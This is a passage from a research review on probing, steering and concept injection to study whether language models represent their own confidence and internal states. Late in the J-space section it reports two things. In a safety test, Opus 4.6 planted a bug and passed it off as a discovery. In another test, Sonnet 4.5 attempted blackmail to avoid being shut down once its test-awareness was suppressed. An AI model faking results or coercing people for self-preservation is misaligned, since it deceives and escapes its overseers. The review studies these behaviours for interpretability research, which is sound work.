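Gemma caught some of the wrong answers when asked to check them. The experimenters scored each predictor of which errors it would catch by how often the predictor ranked a randomly chosen caught error above a randomly chosen missed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Log-probabilities scored 0.48, Gemma's stated confidence 0.74, and a probe at the newline 0.96. The newline comes before the request to check the answer, so whether Gemma would catch an error was largely determined before the request.

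The probe predicts Gemma's verdict well, but that verdict is often mistaken. Over all the questions, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. If this signal represents error, it can also misrepresent it, as some philosophers require of a representation.

Gemma was also given wrong answers written by another model and labelled "the candidate's answer". It approved 31 percent of the plausible ones, 11 percent of those that were related but clearly wrong, and 2 percent of those from an unrelated field, compared with 59 percent of its own errors on the same questions. The higher rate for its own errors is expected, because a model tends to produce answers that it would also approve. The questions stayed the same while the answers changed, so the obscurity of the topic can't explain these differences. This removes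 much of the doubt left by the swap experiment.

A probe trained on Gemma's own answers could also predict its verdicts on the candidate's answers. This counts against the strongest reading of the signal, that it represents Gemma's own error. The state at the newline may represent only that an answer doesn't fit the question, whoever gave it. Fleming and Daw's second-order calculation doesn't settle which of these is represented either.

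Kumaran and colleagues also report that a probe at the newline can help predict which errors Gemma can fix. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence and the strength of its verdict predicted which new answers were right no better than chance, while the newline probe scored 0.61. The probe's lead is small, since a classifier given only the wording and length of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting correct second answers. The evidence was stronger in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the probe scored 0.86.

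To test whether Gemma uses the newline's signal in its verdicts, the experimenters again replaced the answer's tokens with averages. They measured performance with d′, which is 0 when the verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The replacement lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's original activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74 percent of the loss.

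### Signals that can be read but do nothing

In both the rating and error-detection experiments, probes also succeeded at positions where interventions had no effect. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Behaviour | Position | Can a probe read the signal? | Does steering or restoring it matter? | Does averaging it out matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Colon before the answer | Weakly | No | No |
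| Ratings | Newline after the answer | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Ratings | Next token | Yes | No | No |
| Ratings | Final colon | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Verdicts | Last token of the answer | Yes | Yes | Severely |
| Verdicts | Newline after the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdicts | Next token | Yes | No | No |

The token right after the newline is the clearest case. Tokens take in information from earlier ones whether or not later tokens use it, so this token probably picks up a copy of the confidence signal from the newline. The final colon gets the signal by other routes, so changing this copy has little effect there.

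A change can also come at too late a layer to have much effect. The newline's activations explained the most variance beyond log-probabilities at layer 40, but steering them worked best at layers 21 to 25. In the short prompt, information moved from the newline to the final colon mainly at layers 30 to 36. A probe can still read the signal easily at layer 40, but altering it there should do little because the transfer is mostly finished. Someone who chose the steering layer by probe accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one.

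A probe applied in the right place may still find a direction that the model does not use, as happened in the small network that Emneby and colleagues steered.

A signal can also affect one behaviour but not another. When Kumaran and colleagues steered at the colon before the answer, the ratings they collected didn't change. In the abstention test, they steered at a colon in the same place, just before Gemma's choice, and changed how often it declined. The prompts differed, since a model reading a multiple-choice question has already seen the possible answers by that point. But a claim that a model uses a signal has to specify what it uses it for, and an experiment on ratings can't show that a signal has no role in declining.

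Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a gap between the information about accuracy inside models and the confidence they report. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right. A probe could predict this success rate from the model's activations (a correlation of 0.80), even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04).

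Steering the models along a direction for stated confidence greatly changed the confidence they reported. It could raise Mistral-7B's average confidence on maths problems from 65 percent to 99 percent, or lower it to 23 percent. So the models used this direction when reporting their confidence. Miao and Ungar argue that the models largely fail to use the information about accuracy in these reports.

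Perpendicular directions alone don't establish this, because two probes can use them and still give similar readings if the activations along those directions rise and fall together. A practical test by Miao and Ungar is more persuasive. Their system reads the accuracy signal and steers the stated confidence to match it, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. The improvement would have been much smaller if the models' stated confidence had already reflected that signal.

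### What partial disruption shows about necessity

Steering and restoring can show that a model uses a signal. To test whether the model needs it, the experimenters replaced the newline's activations with their average over many answers, which removed whatever distinguished one answer from another. This only partly changed Gemma's ratings. Its verdicts on its own answers hardly changed, with d′ moving by no more than 0.06 at any layer.

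This shows that Gemma can check its answers without the newline's copy of the signal, but not that it can do so without any copy. The last token of the answer seems to hold another one. When Kumaran and colleagues averaged out that token alone at layer 27, d′ was 0.82. When they averaged out the newline as well, d′ fell to 0.31, so the newline did make a difference once the last token had been averaged out.

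Longer reasoning gives a model more places to retrieve information about confidence if one is disrupted. Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, behaved much like Gemma in the patching and swap experiments on ratings, but averaging out the newline had no effect on its ratings. Probes found information about confidence throughout the written reasoning, mostly near the end. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model could retrieve the information from there at the final colon, instead of from the newline. So a null result from one position is especially weak evidence for current models that reason at length.

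Removing a whole circuit makes more sense. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, did this with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that gave high confidence to wrong answers. They replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and kept the cases where confidence then dropped sharply. They compared activations between the two versions to identify the connections that raised confidence in the wrong answer. They measured confidence as the gap between the model's scores for high numbers, such as 90, and low ones, such as 10. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of this gap.

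Zhao and colleagues also disabled the ten most important components in Qwen, first one at a time and then together. The separate effects added up to about 20 points on their scale, but the joint effect was only 8.5. The components may lie along shared routes, so that disabling one already blocks much of what the others contribute. Gemma's newline shows the opposite pattern, with no effect alone and a clear effect in combination. The effect of removing a single part can therefore overstate or understate how much the model depends on it.

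The circuit made the models sound sure of wrong answers. Disabling its main components brought their stated confidence much closer to their accuracy, but that doesn't establish that they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A model that stated its average accuracy every time would be perfectly calibrated without being able to do this. The models evidently needed the circuit to produce most of their inflated confidence, but this doesn't show that a model must represent its uncertainty in order to reason about it.

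Total disruption can be uninformative too. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost completely destroyed Gemma's ability to check its answers, but no system could check an answer it can't read. Testing the prerequisite claim requires an experiment that removes the information about confidence from every position and layer while leaving the question and answer intact. If the model could still sort its right answers from its wrong ones, it would be a possible counterexample to the claim. None of these experiments removed the signal that thoroughly, so their partial effects show only that Gemma does not depend on any one copy of the signal.

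## Experiments that remove or swap what a model is thinking about

The experiments on Gemma disrupted one copy of its confidence signal at a time, and other copies could take over. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) removed much more at once. They deleted the ideas that a model was closest to putting into words, at every token and across many layers, then checked which abilities remained. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Most of the ideas they removed or replaced were about things like spiders, languages and countries, so the results are more informative about reasoning in general than about a model's reasoning about itself.

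The design comes from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. On this theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays the same role in a language model, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

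### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put a conscious thought into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. Let h(t) be the list of numbers for token t at some middle layer, and z(t′) the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. A tiny change in h(t) leads to a change in z(t′). The Jacobian, ∂z(t′)/∂h(t), is a table of how much each number in z moves for each number in h. For each layer, they computed

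J = the average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) over tokens t, tokens t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 passages of text.

To read an activation h, they then calculated

softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

Here W is the table the model uses to turn last-layer numbers into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. This method, called the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of the words that h makes the model more likely to say.

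The averaging is essential because it lets the lens pick up ideas that a model could mention but isn't about to. In a question about legs, a state for "spider" pushes the model towards saying "8", but in most other passages it doesn't. The average mostly keeps what those passages have in common, which is a push towards saying "spider".

Each word in the model's vocabulary corresponds to one direction in the activations, and about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of a limited number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. The lens returns mostly noise in the first third of the layers and shows the next token in the last few. The experiments therefore target the layers in between.

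### Swapping a spider for an ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", and neither does the right answer, "8". Yet the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this state, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the spider direction and the ant direction each activation h contained, and exchanged the two amounts. If h contains 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, for example, it becomes

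h − 4 × spider + 4 × ant.

Everything else in the activation stays the same. After this swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

They repeated the test on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, each time replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the swap in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

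Swapping the animals, which are the middle step, took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This is evidence against the possibility that the spider direction might contain a little of "8", so that swapping the animals just replaces one answer with another. If that were the case, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. For each middle step, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. Only 10 to 15 percent of this direction's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the model's answer on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when they held the relevant J-space directions at their normal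 values. Most of the information about the middle step therefore lay outside the J-space, but the model's reasoning depended mainly on the small part inside it.

The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps like this worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that the lens misses.

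### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model could manage without such states by removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They left in place any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model wouldn't fail just because they had deleted the answer.

With the widest band, accuracy on the questions with an unspoken middle step dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting facts from a passage. Its scores on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and a simple cipher fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

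Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that the model keeps without its J-space. That fits the multiple-choice results. But on TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer, its score also fell well below Haiku's. So whether the model needs the J-space to recall a fact may depend on how the question is asked.

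A system could answer the question about legs without representing a spider if it had memorised a direct link from "spins webs" to "8". The near-total failure suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had no such shortcut for most of the questions. This is evidence that the intermediate representation is necessary, but only for this model as trained.

Writing can also reduce a model's need for an internal state. With the J-space removed, the model did much better on school maths problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written text holds what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

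### Using a property without being able to report it

The most useful result for the prerequisite claim comes from giving a model several tasks that depend on the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
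| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. The word for the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in all the tasks, including those where swapping it made no difference. As with some of Gemma's confidence signals, the lens could detect a state that had no effect on the task.

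The model must still use some representation of the language to continue in Spanish, and that representation evidently lies outside the part of the J-space that the experimenters altered. This shows that acting on a property and reasoning about it can depend on different internal states, but it doesn't refute the claim that a system must represent a property before it can reason about it.

A second experiment used a property that doesn't normally enter the J-space. When a model continues text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. The lens showed no numbers while Sonnet 4.5 did this, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. But when asked for the count, the model brought it into the J-space, and it answered "46" normally and "65" after the swap. The swap also changed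 its answer from F to S when it was asked only for the first letter of the count.

The same division could exist for self-knowledge. A model might use one state to decline questions it can't answer and another to explain why it declined. Its explanation could then be wrong even when it declines the right questions. Blindsight involves a similar separation in people.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't depend on the J-space "automatic", and suggest that this independence could define automatic processing in a language model. Non-automatic reasoning would then need the J-space by definition. The experiments are informative only where there is a separate reason to call a task automatic, as there is for continuing a passage in the same language. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

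A model can also need a representation of something to avoid naming it, even when it can name it without that representation. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. Removing the France direction from the early part of the J-space layers left Sonnet 4.5 still able to say which country the sentence described. But when told to name a different country, it wrongly said France about five times as often as before, across 63 prompts of this kind. Removing the direction for some other country had a much smaller effect. Ethical constraints might work similarly, although the representation removed here was of France, not of the rule against mentioning it.

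### What the J-space contains about the model itself

The lens sometimes shows words that look like comments on the model's own processing or conduct. In most cases, Gurnee and colleagues observed these words without altering them, so nobody knows whether the model uses them.

Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens still showed "bridge", and also "damn". Across 40 such concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of trials and "damn" in 82 percent. For the base model, which is the same model before it is trained to be an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

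The comparison doesn't establish that the model noticed its own failure, although it looks that way. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so the instruction and the failure almost always occurred together. The instruction alone might bring up thoughts of failing, as Gurnee and colleagues concede. A better test could use a milder instruction, such as telling the model that the concept is irrelevant, which sometimes keeps the concept out of the J-space. If "damn" tracks failure, it should appear more often in trials where the concept enters the J-space.

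When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the J-space at the start of its turn. They also appeared in 12 long conversations in which the assistant gradually moved away from its usual character, but not when the model was speaking as Claude. The base model never ranked these words highly on the same conversations. However, a different model had written the 12 conversations, and the researchers inserted them as if they were Sonnet 4.5's own. The words may appear because the text doesn't sound like Claude, which an outside reader could also notice, so they are not yet evidence that a model detects drift in its own goals.

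The third case is a conflict with no visible effect. The researchers found questions on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, much more strongly than after an inserted factual error. Yet the model argued for the inserted option 88 percent of the time, compared with only 3 percent after factual errors and other plainly wrong answers. If "BUT" represents a conflict with the model's preferences, the model rarely acts on that conflict here.

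Safety tests of the later Opus 4.6 produced similar observations. In one test, the model failed to find a bug in software and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed plans and "fake" on the word "add", before the model wrote anything about deception. "Fake" might describe the bug or the model's dishonesty, and a list of words isn't enough to tell which.

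In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without intervention, it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs and described the situation as a test in 71 percent of them. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

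The model's recognition that it was being tested contributed to its good behaviour, but that recognition concerns its situation, not its rules. In most runs the model still refused to blackmail, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever happens to the model. The experiment didn't remove whatever produced those refusals, so it doesn't show whether the model needs a representation of its own ethical constraints.

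Removing the J-space also made the model's descriptions of its own experience more detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when it described the feelings of someone opening an unexpected letter, so the effect isn't specific to self-knowledge. The J-space is also involved in a model's reports of concepts that researchers plant in its activations, and in the honesty gains from counterfactual reflection training, which teaches a model what to say if asked to reflect.

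### How far the results extend to self-knowledge

None of the fourteen tasks in the main removal experiment required the model to rate its confidence, decline questions it couldn't answer or predict what it could do. Adding such a task wouldn't be enough, because if the model could no longer explain its doubts after losing the J-space, it might have lost the ability to reason through several steps about anything.

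A swap would be more specific. Suppose an experimenter swaps "certain" and "unsure" in the J-space while a model is deciding whether to look something up. If the model's plan changes but its knowledge of the subject doesn't, its planning must use that state. This would resemble the effect of silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in rats. To test whether the state is necessary, the experimenter would then remove it and check whether the model still plans well when it lacks knowledge, perhaps by using other cues such as how obscure the topic is.

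Even a successful swap wouldn't show that "unsure" accurately describes the model. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" became much more active in the J-space, but a probe of the rest of the activations still didn't detect Python. The probe responded strongly to real Python code. So a word can be active in the J-space when the state it seems to describe is absent. A model instructed to sound humble might have "unsure" active in its J-space without being any less likely to be right.

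The lens's limits matter more for studying self-knowledge than for studying concepts like spiders. It has one direction per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", and it has no entry for "I was guessing". It also returns a flat list, so if "fail" and "thinking" appear together, we can't tell who failed or at what. This matters because a metarepresentation has to be about a particular state of the system. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space holds representations of the model's other states or just first-order content in a more accessible form.

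Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. In one commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) distinguish two abilities that their version of workspace theory requires. Global availability is the ability to select information and use it flexibly, and self-monitoring is the ability to gather information about oneself and reason with it. They think the J-space provides global availability, but find only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also note that the base model seems to have a workspace without self-monitoring. If so, a system can have the internal means for flexible reasoning before it represents much about itself.

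Dehaene and Naccache called for tests of whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the limits of a model's knowledge. They treat the word "damn" as roughly this kind of result, and say it appears after the model fails to suppress a thought. That goes beyond the evidence, since the instruction to suppress the thought might produce the word without any failure.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses, Patrick Butlin and three other AI consciousness researchers accept that some of the model's representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single workspace. The lens selects directions by how much they influence what the model says, so it would tend to find influential ones even if they worked through unrelated mechanisms. Whether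 there is a single workspace matters for theories of consciousness, but less for the prerequisite claim, which could be true whether or not the representations a model reasons with share a mechanism.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, which makes it less likely that they are peculiar to Claude. But on some prompts, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer worked about equally well, so the evidence that Qwen works out the middle step first is weaker there. Nanda also expects that removing a concept through the lens deletes only part of it and disturbs other things. The model might therefore still do a task by using what remains of the concept, or fail at it because of the side effects.

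Nanda's team also has a preliminary result more closely related to uncertainty. When Qwen reads an ambiguous sentence, the lens shows Chinese characters for "what does this mean", and these seem to affect how the model processes the sentence. The model could be representing its own failure to understand and using that representation, or it could be representing only that the sentence has two meanings. An experimenter could distinguish these by comparing ambiguous sentences that the model interprets correctly with equally ambiguous ones that it gets wrong.

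## Experiments that plant a concept and ask whether the model notices

When a word such as "damn" appears in a model's J-space, nobody can check whether it is a comment on the model's own processing, because nobody knows what that processing was. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem by planting a known concept in a model's activations and then asking the model whether it noticed anything. This method, called concept injection, is one of the most direct attempts to find out whether language models have metarepresentations.

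Lindsey got a direction for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials he added the bread direction to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the reply. He counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently said yes, named the concept, and reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept. The last condition matters because a model steered towards bread soon starts talking about bread, and could then work out what had happened from its own words.

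Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the response, and a model injected with "dust" described seeing a faint speck of it.

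The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the planted word.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

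1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description would change if the state changed.
3. Internality: the model doesn't infer the state from text it has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about the state before describing it, instead of turning the state straight into words.

The fourth criterion excludes cases that meet the other three. Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards the concept of love and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because the steering makes that word likely. The answer is true and depends on the model's state, but the model needn't have recognised anything before it finished the sentence.

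A yes-or-no question is harder to answer this way, because planting the concept "bread" doesn't push the model towards saying "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar argument by Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who worry that an intervention may cause a true report without acting through the state the report describes. Morris and Plunkett consider the yes-or-no detection question the strongest existing test against this. Lindsey treats it as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and doesn't claim to have shown a metarepresentation directly.

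Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to normal use. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the model's reply for it, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the written reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim the word as its own, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect, so the model was using its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own.

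This resembles noticing goal drift, because the model compares what it did with what it had been about to do, though the comparison covers only one word. Lindsey suggests that the model may only be checking how likely the word was, given its earlier activations, which doesn't require it to represent an intention as an intention.

### A bias towards "yes"

Injection might just make a model more inclined to say yes. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts before unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", and found no increase in yes answers. But Victor Godet, whose work Macar and colleagues summarise, reported that in Mistral-22B injection shifted the answer towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts.

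In the largest replication, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm in a total of 80 trials without an injection. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54 percent of its coherent replies and Llama in 32 percent.

Plain questions such as "Are you a human?" again produced almost no false yeses, but questions that resembled the experiment produced many more. When the prompt said that the researcher would give Qwen the sensation of having hands in half of the trials, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29 percent of the time at one setting. It also agreed in 16 percent of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many injection layers, a model was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received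 one itself.

At the layers where the models best distinguished themselves from others, they still answered yes more often to the real question than to the absurd ones. Lederman and Mahowald first took the gap between the models' reports about themselves and about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They later noticed that the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. They lost confidence in their interpretation because a similarly long prompt about the model itself also produced few reports.

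A better solution is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three small models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or say "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, the models gave the right label in 44 to 66 percent of injected trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten. They correctly said "none" in 63 to 89 percent of trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the scores would be lower for arbitrary words, but a general readiness to agree can't explain how the models identified the right token.

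### Knowing that something changed without knowing what

Lindsey required the model both to detect the injection and to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these are separate abilities and that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21 percent of Llama's.

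Lederman and Mahowald also argue that a detector sensitive to content should produce wrong guesses related to the planted concept, and that the models' wrong guesses were unrelated to it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they told their automatic grader to accept any guess in the same area of meaning as the concept. A guess of "hamburger" for "food" would have counted as correct, so the guesses marked wrong were unrelated to the concept almost by definition.

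Their other experiments are more convincing. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the injected concept, such as "Bread". This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, as if continued injection had gradually pushed Qwen from "apple" to the right word.

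*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that information about an injected concept can survive after the injection ends. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped and asked whether the model noticed an injection. The text of that exchange was fixed, so any effect on the answer must have come through the model's stored activations for the earlier tokens. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9 percent and 0.8 percent.

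These are next-token probabilities, not the share of replies that were "yes", and they depend heavily on the prompt. The most accurate of 24 prompts combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with a block of meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document had the opposite effect and raised false alarms to 97 percent.

The experimenters also gave Qwen a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They read its answer from a layer near the end of the network. With the explanatory document, the answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, about a third of the possible 3.17. Qwen was right 99.7 percent of the time for "programming", but "programming" and "truth" together made up three quarters of all its answers, so this result resembles the habit of guessing "apple". The result for "love" is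 better evidence, because Qwen's probability of choosing it was 39 percent after an injection of "love", compared with an average of 5 percent.

So some content does survive, but as Lederman and Mahowald point out, the process that detects injections may not use it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their readings don't show that the model recognises the concept. With the prompt that gave the best reading of the concept, at 1.66 bits, the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. Whether detection uses the content matters for metarepresentation, because a model that registers only "something is off" represents much less about itself than one that registers "I have a thought about bread that doesn't belong here".

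### A strange thought or a strange prompt

The report "something is off" might not be about the model. To check for this, Singh and colleagues added trials where only the prompt was strange. It told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it, but the researchers left the model's activations unchanged.

When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", it chose "injection" in 11 percent of trials with an injection, none of the ordinary trials, and 48 percent of trials with the strange prompt. Singh and colleagues then let models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B reported some kind of interference in 78 percent of trials with an injection, but attributed it to an injection in only about half of those reports. With the strange prompt, it attributed the interference to an injection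 in 38 percent of such reports, so it could distinguish an injection from a strange prompt at most slightly.

The depth of the injection may explain this confusion without any self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues used the layer at which each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama 70B was layer 2 of 80. An injection that early probably has much the same effect as changing the words of the prompt. Lindsey's best layer for Opus 4.1 was far deeper. In another of Lindsey's tests, the same model could name a planted word when asked what it was thinking about, and could copy out the sentence it was reading when asked to do that. Lindsey doesn't find this especially surprising, since the two instructions may lead the model to retrieve information from different layers.

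Pearson-Vogel and colleagues object more generally that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so if the model responds by reporting an injection, its report may be right that its state is unusual and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues agree that a model that does monitor its own state could make this mistake. They conclude that the original experiment can't establish self-monitoring, but not that the models lack it.

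### A rule that would pass the test

A model could tell injections from prompts perfectly without meeting Singh and colleagues' second condition for introspection, second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation of the model's own states. Singh and colleagues compare an ordinary computer program, which just uses the values in its memory, with a reflective one, such as a 3-Lisp program, which can also get a description of those values and act on it. Every language model uses its activations as an ordinary program uses its values. The question is whether any model also represents its activations, as a reflective program can represent its values.

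Accurate reports can't settle whether a model represents its own activations as activations. Suppose the overall size of a model's activations is normally about 100 and an injection raises it to 140. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size exceeds 120. Its reports would be accurate, depend on the internal state and not rely on earlier output, so they would meet Lindsey's first three criteria. The size of the activations would even count as a used representation. But nothing in the rule represents the activations as activations, any more than the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature as a temperature. The rule would also print the same sentence if a strange prompt, rather than an injection, raised the size to 130.

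Real models don't follow this rule. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected random directions of the same size as the concepts, the probability of "yes" rose by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concepts. Random directions also failed in Zou and colleagues' ten-token test. The models therefore respond to something more specific than size, but a detector for that could be just as mechanical as the rule.

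### How the models detect an injection

Macar and colleagues looked for the detector in Gemma 3 27B, using a tool that breaks the network's computations into features that each respond to one kind of content. They found what they call gate features, which are most active when there is no injection and make the model answer "no" by default. A very large number of other features earlier in the network each respond to changes in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Resetting the gates reduced the model's ability to name the concept much less, from 58 to 46 percent, in tests where they forced it to say that it had detected one. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate.

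The circuit is also evidence against the simplest kind of bias towards "yes", in which some concepts happen to lie along a direction that makes agreement more likely. If this bias alone explained detection, adding the difference between two concepts might trigger detection, but adding its opposite would not. Both triggered detection in 23 percent of the pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well.

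The layout resembles the circuit for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where evidence also switches off a default reply. We can't tell from such a layout whether the evidence is about the world or about the model itself.

Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One group, which they also call gates, mainly controls whether the model reports an injection, and another, which they call routers, mainly controls which token it names. When they combined the gates' outputs from an injection at one token with the routers' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the routers' token in about 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gates' token in 3 to 5 percent. When they reset the gates, the models mostly answered "none", even if the routers still supplied a location. A model can thus contain the information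 needed for a report without making one.

Zou and colleagues reject the idea that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They argue that a model that detects a change inside itself has introspective access if its report depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model's own output and doesn't just translate the change into words. Much of their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is therefore about how strict the criteria for introspection should be. The detector that Macar and colleagues found responds to many kinds of injected change, as Singh and colleagues would want, but Macar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the detector plays any part in other kinds of self-report.

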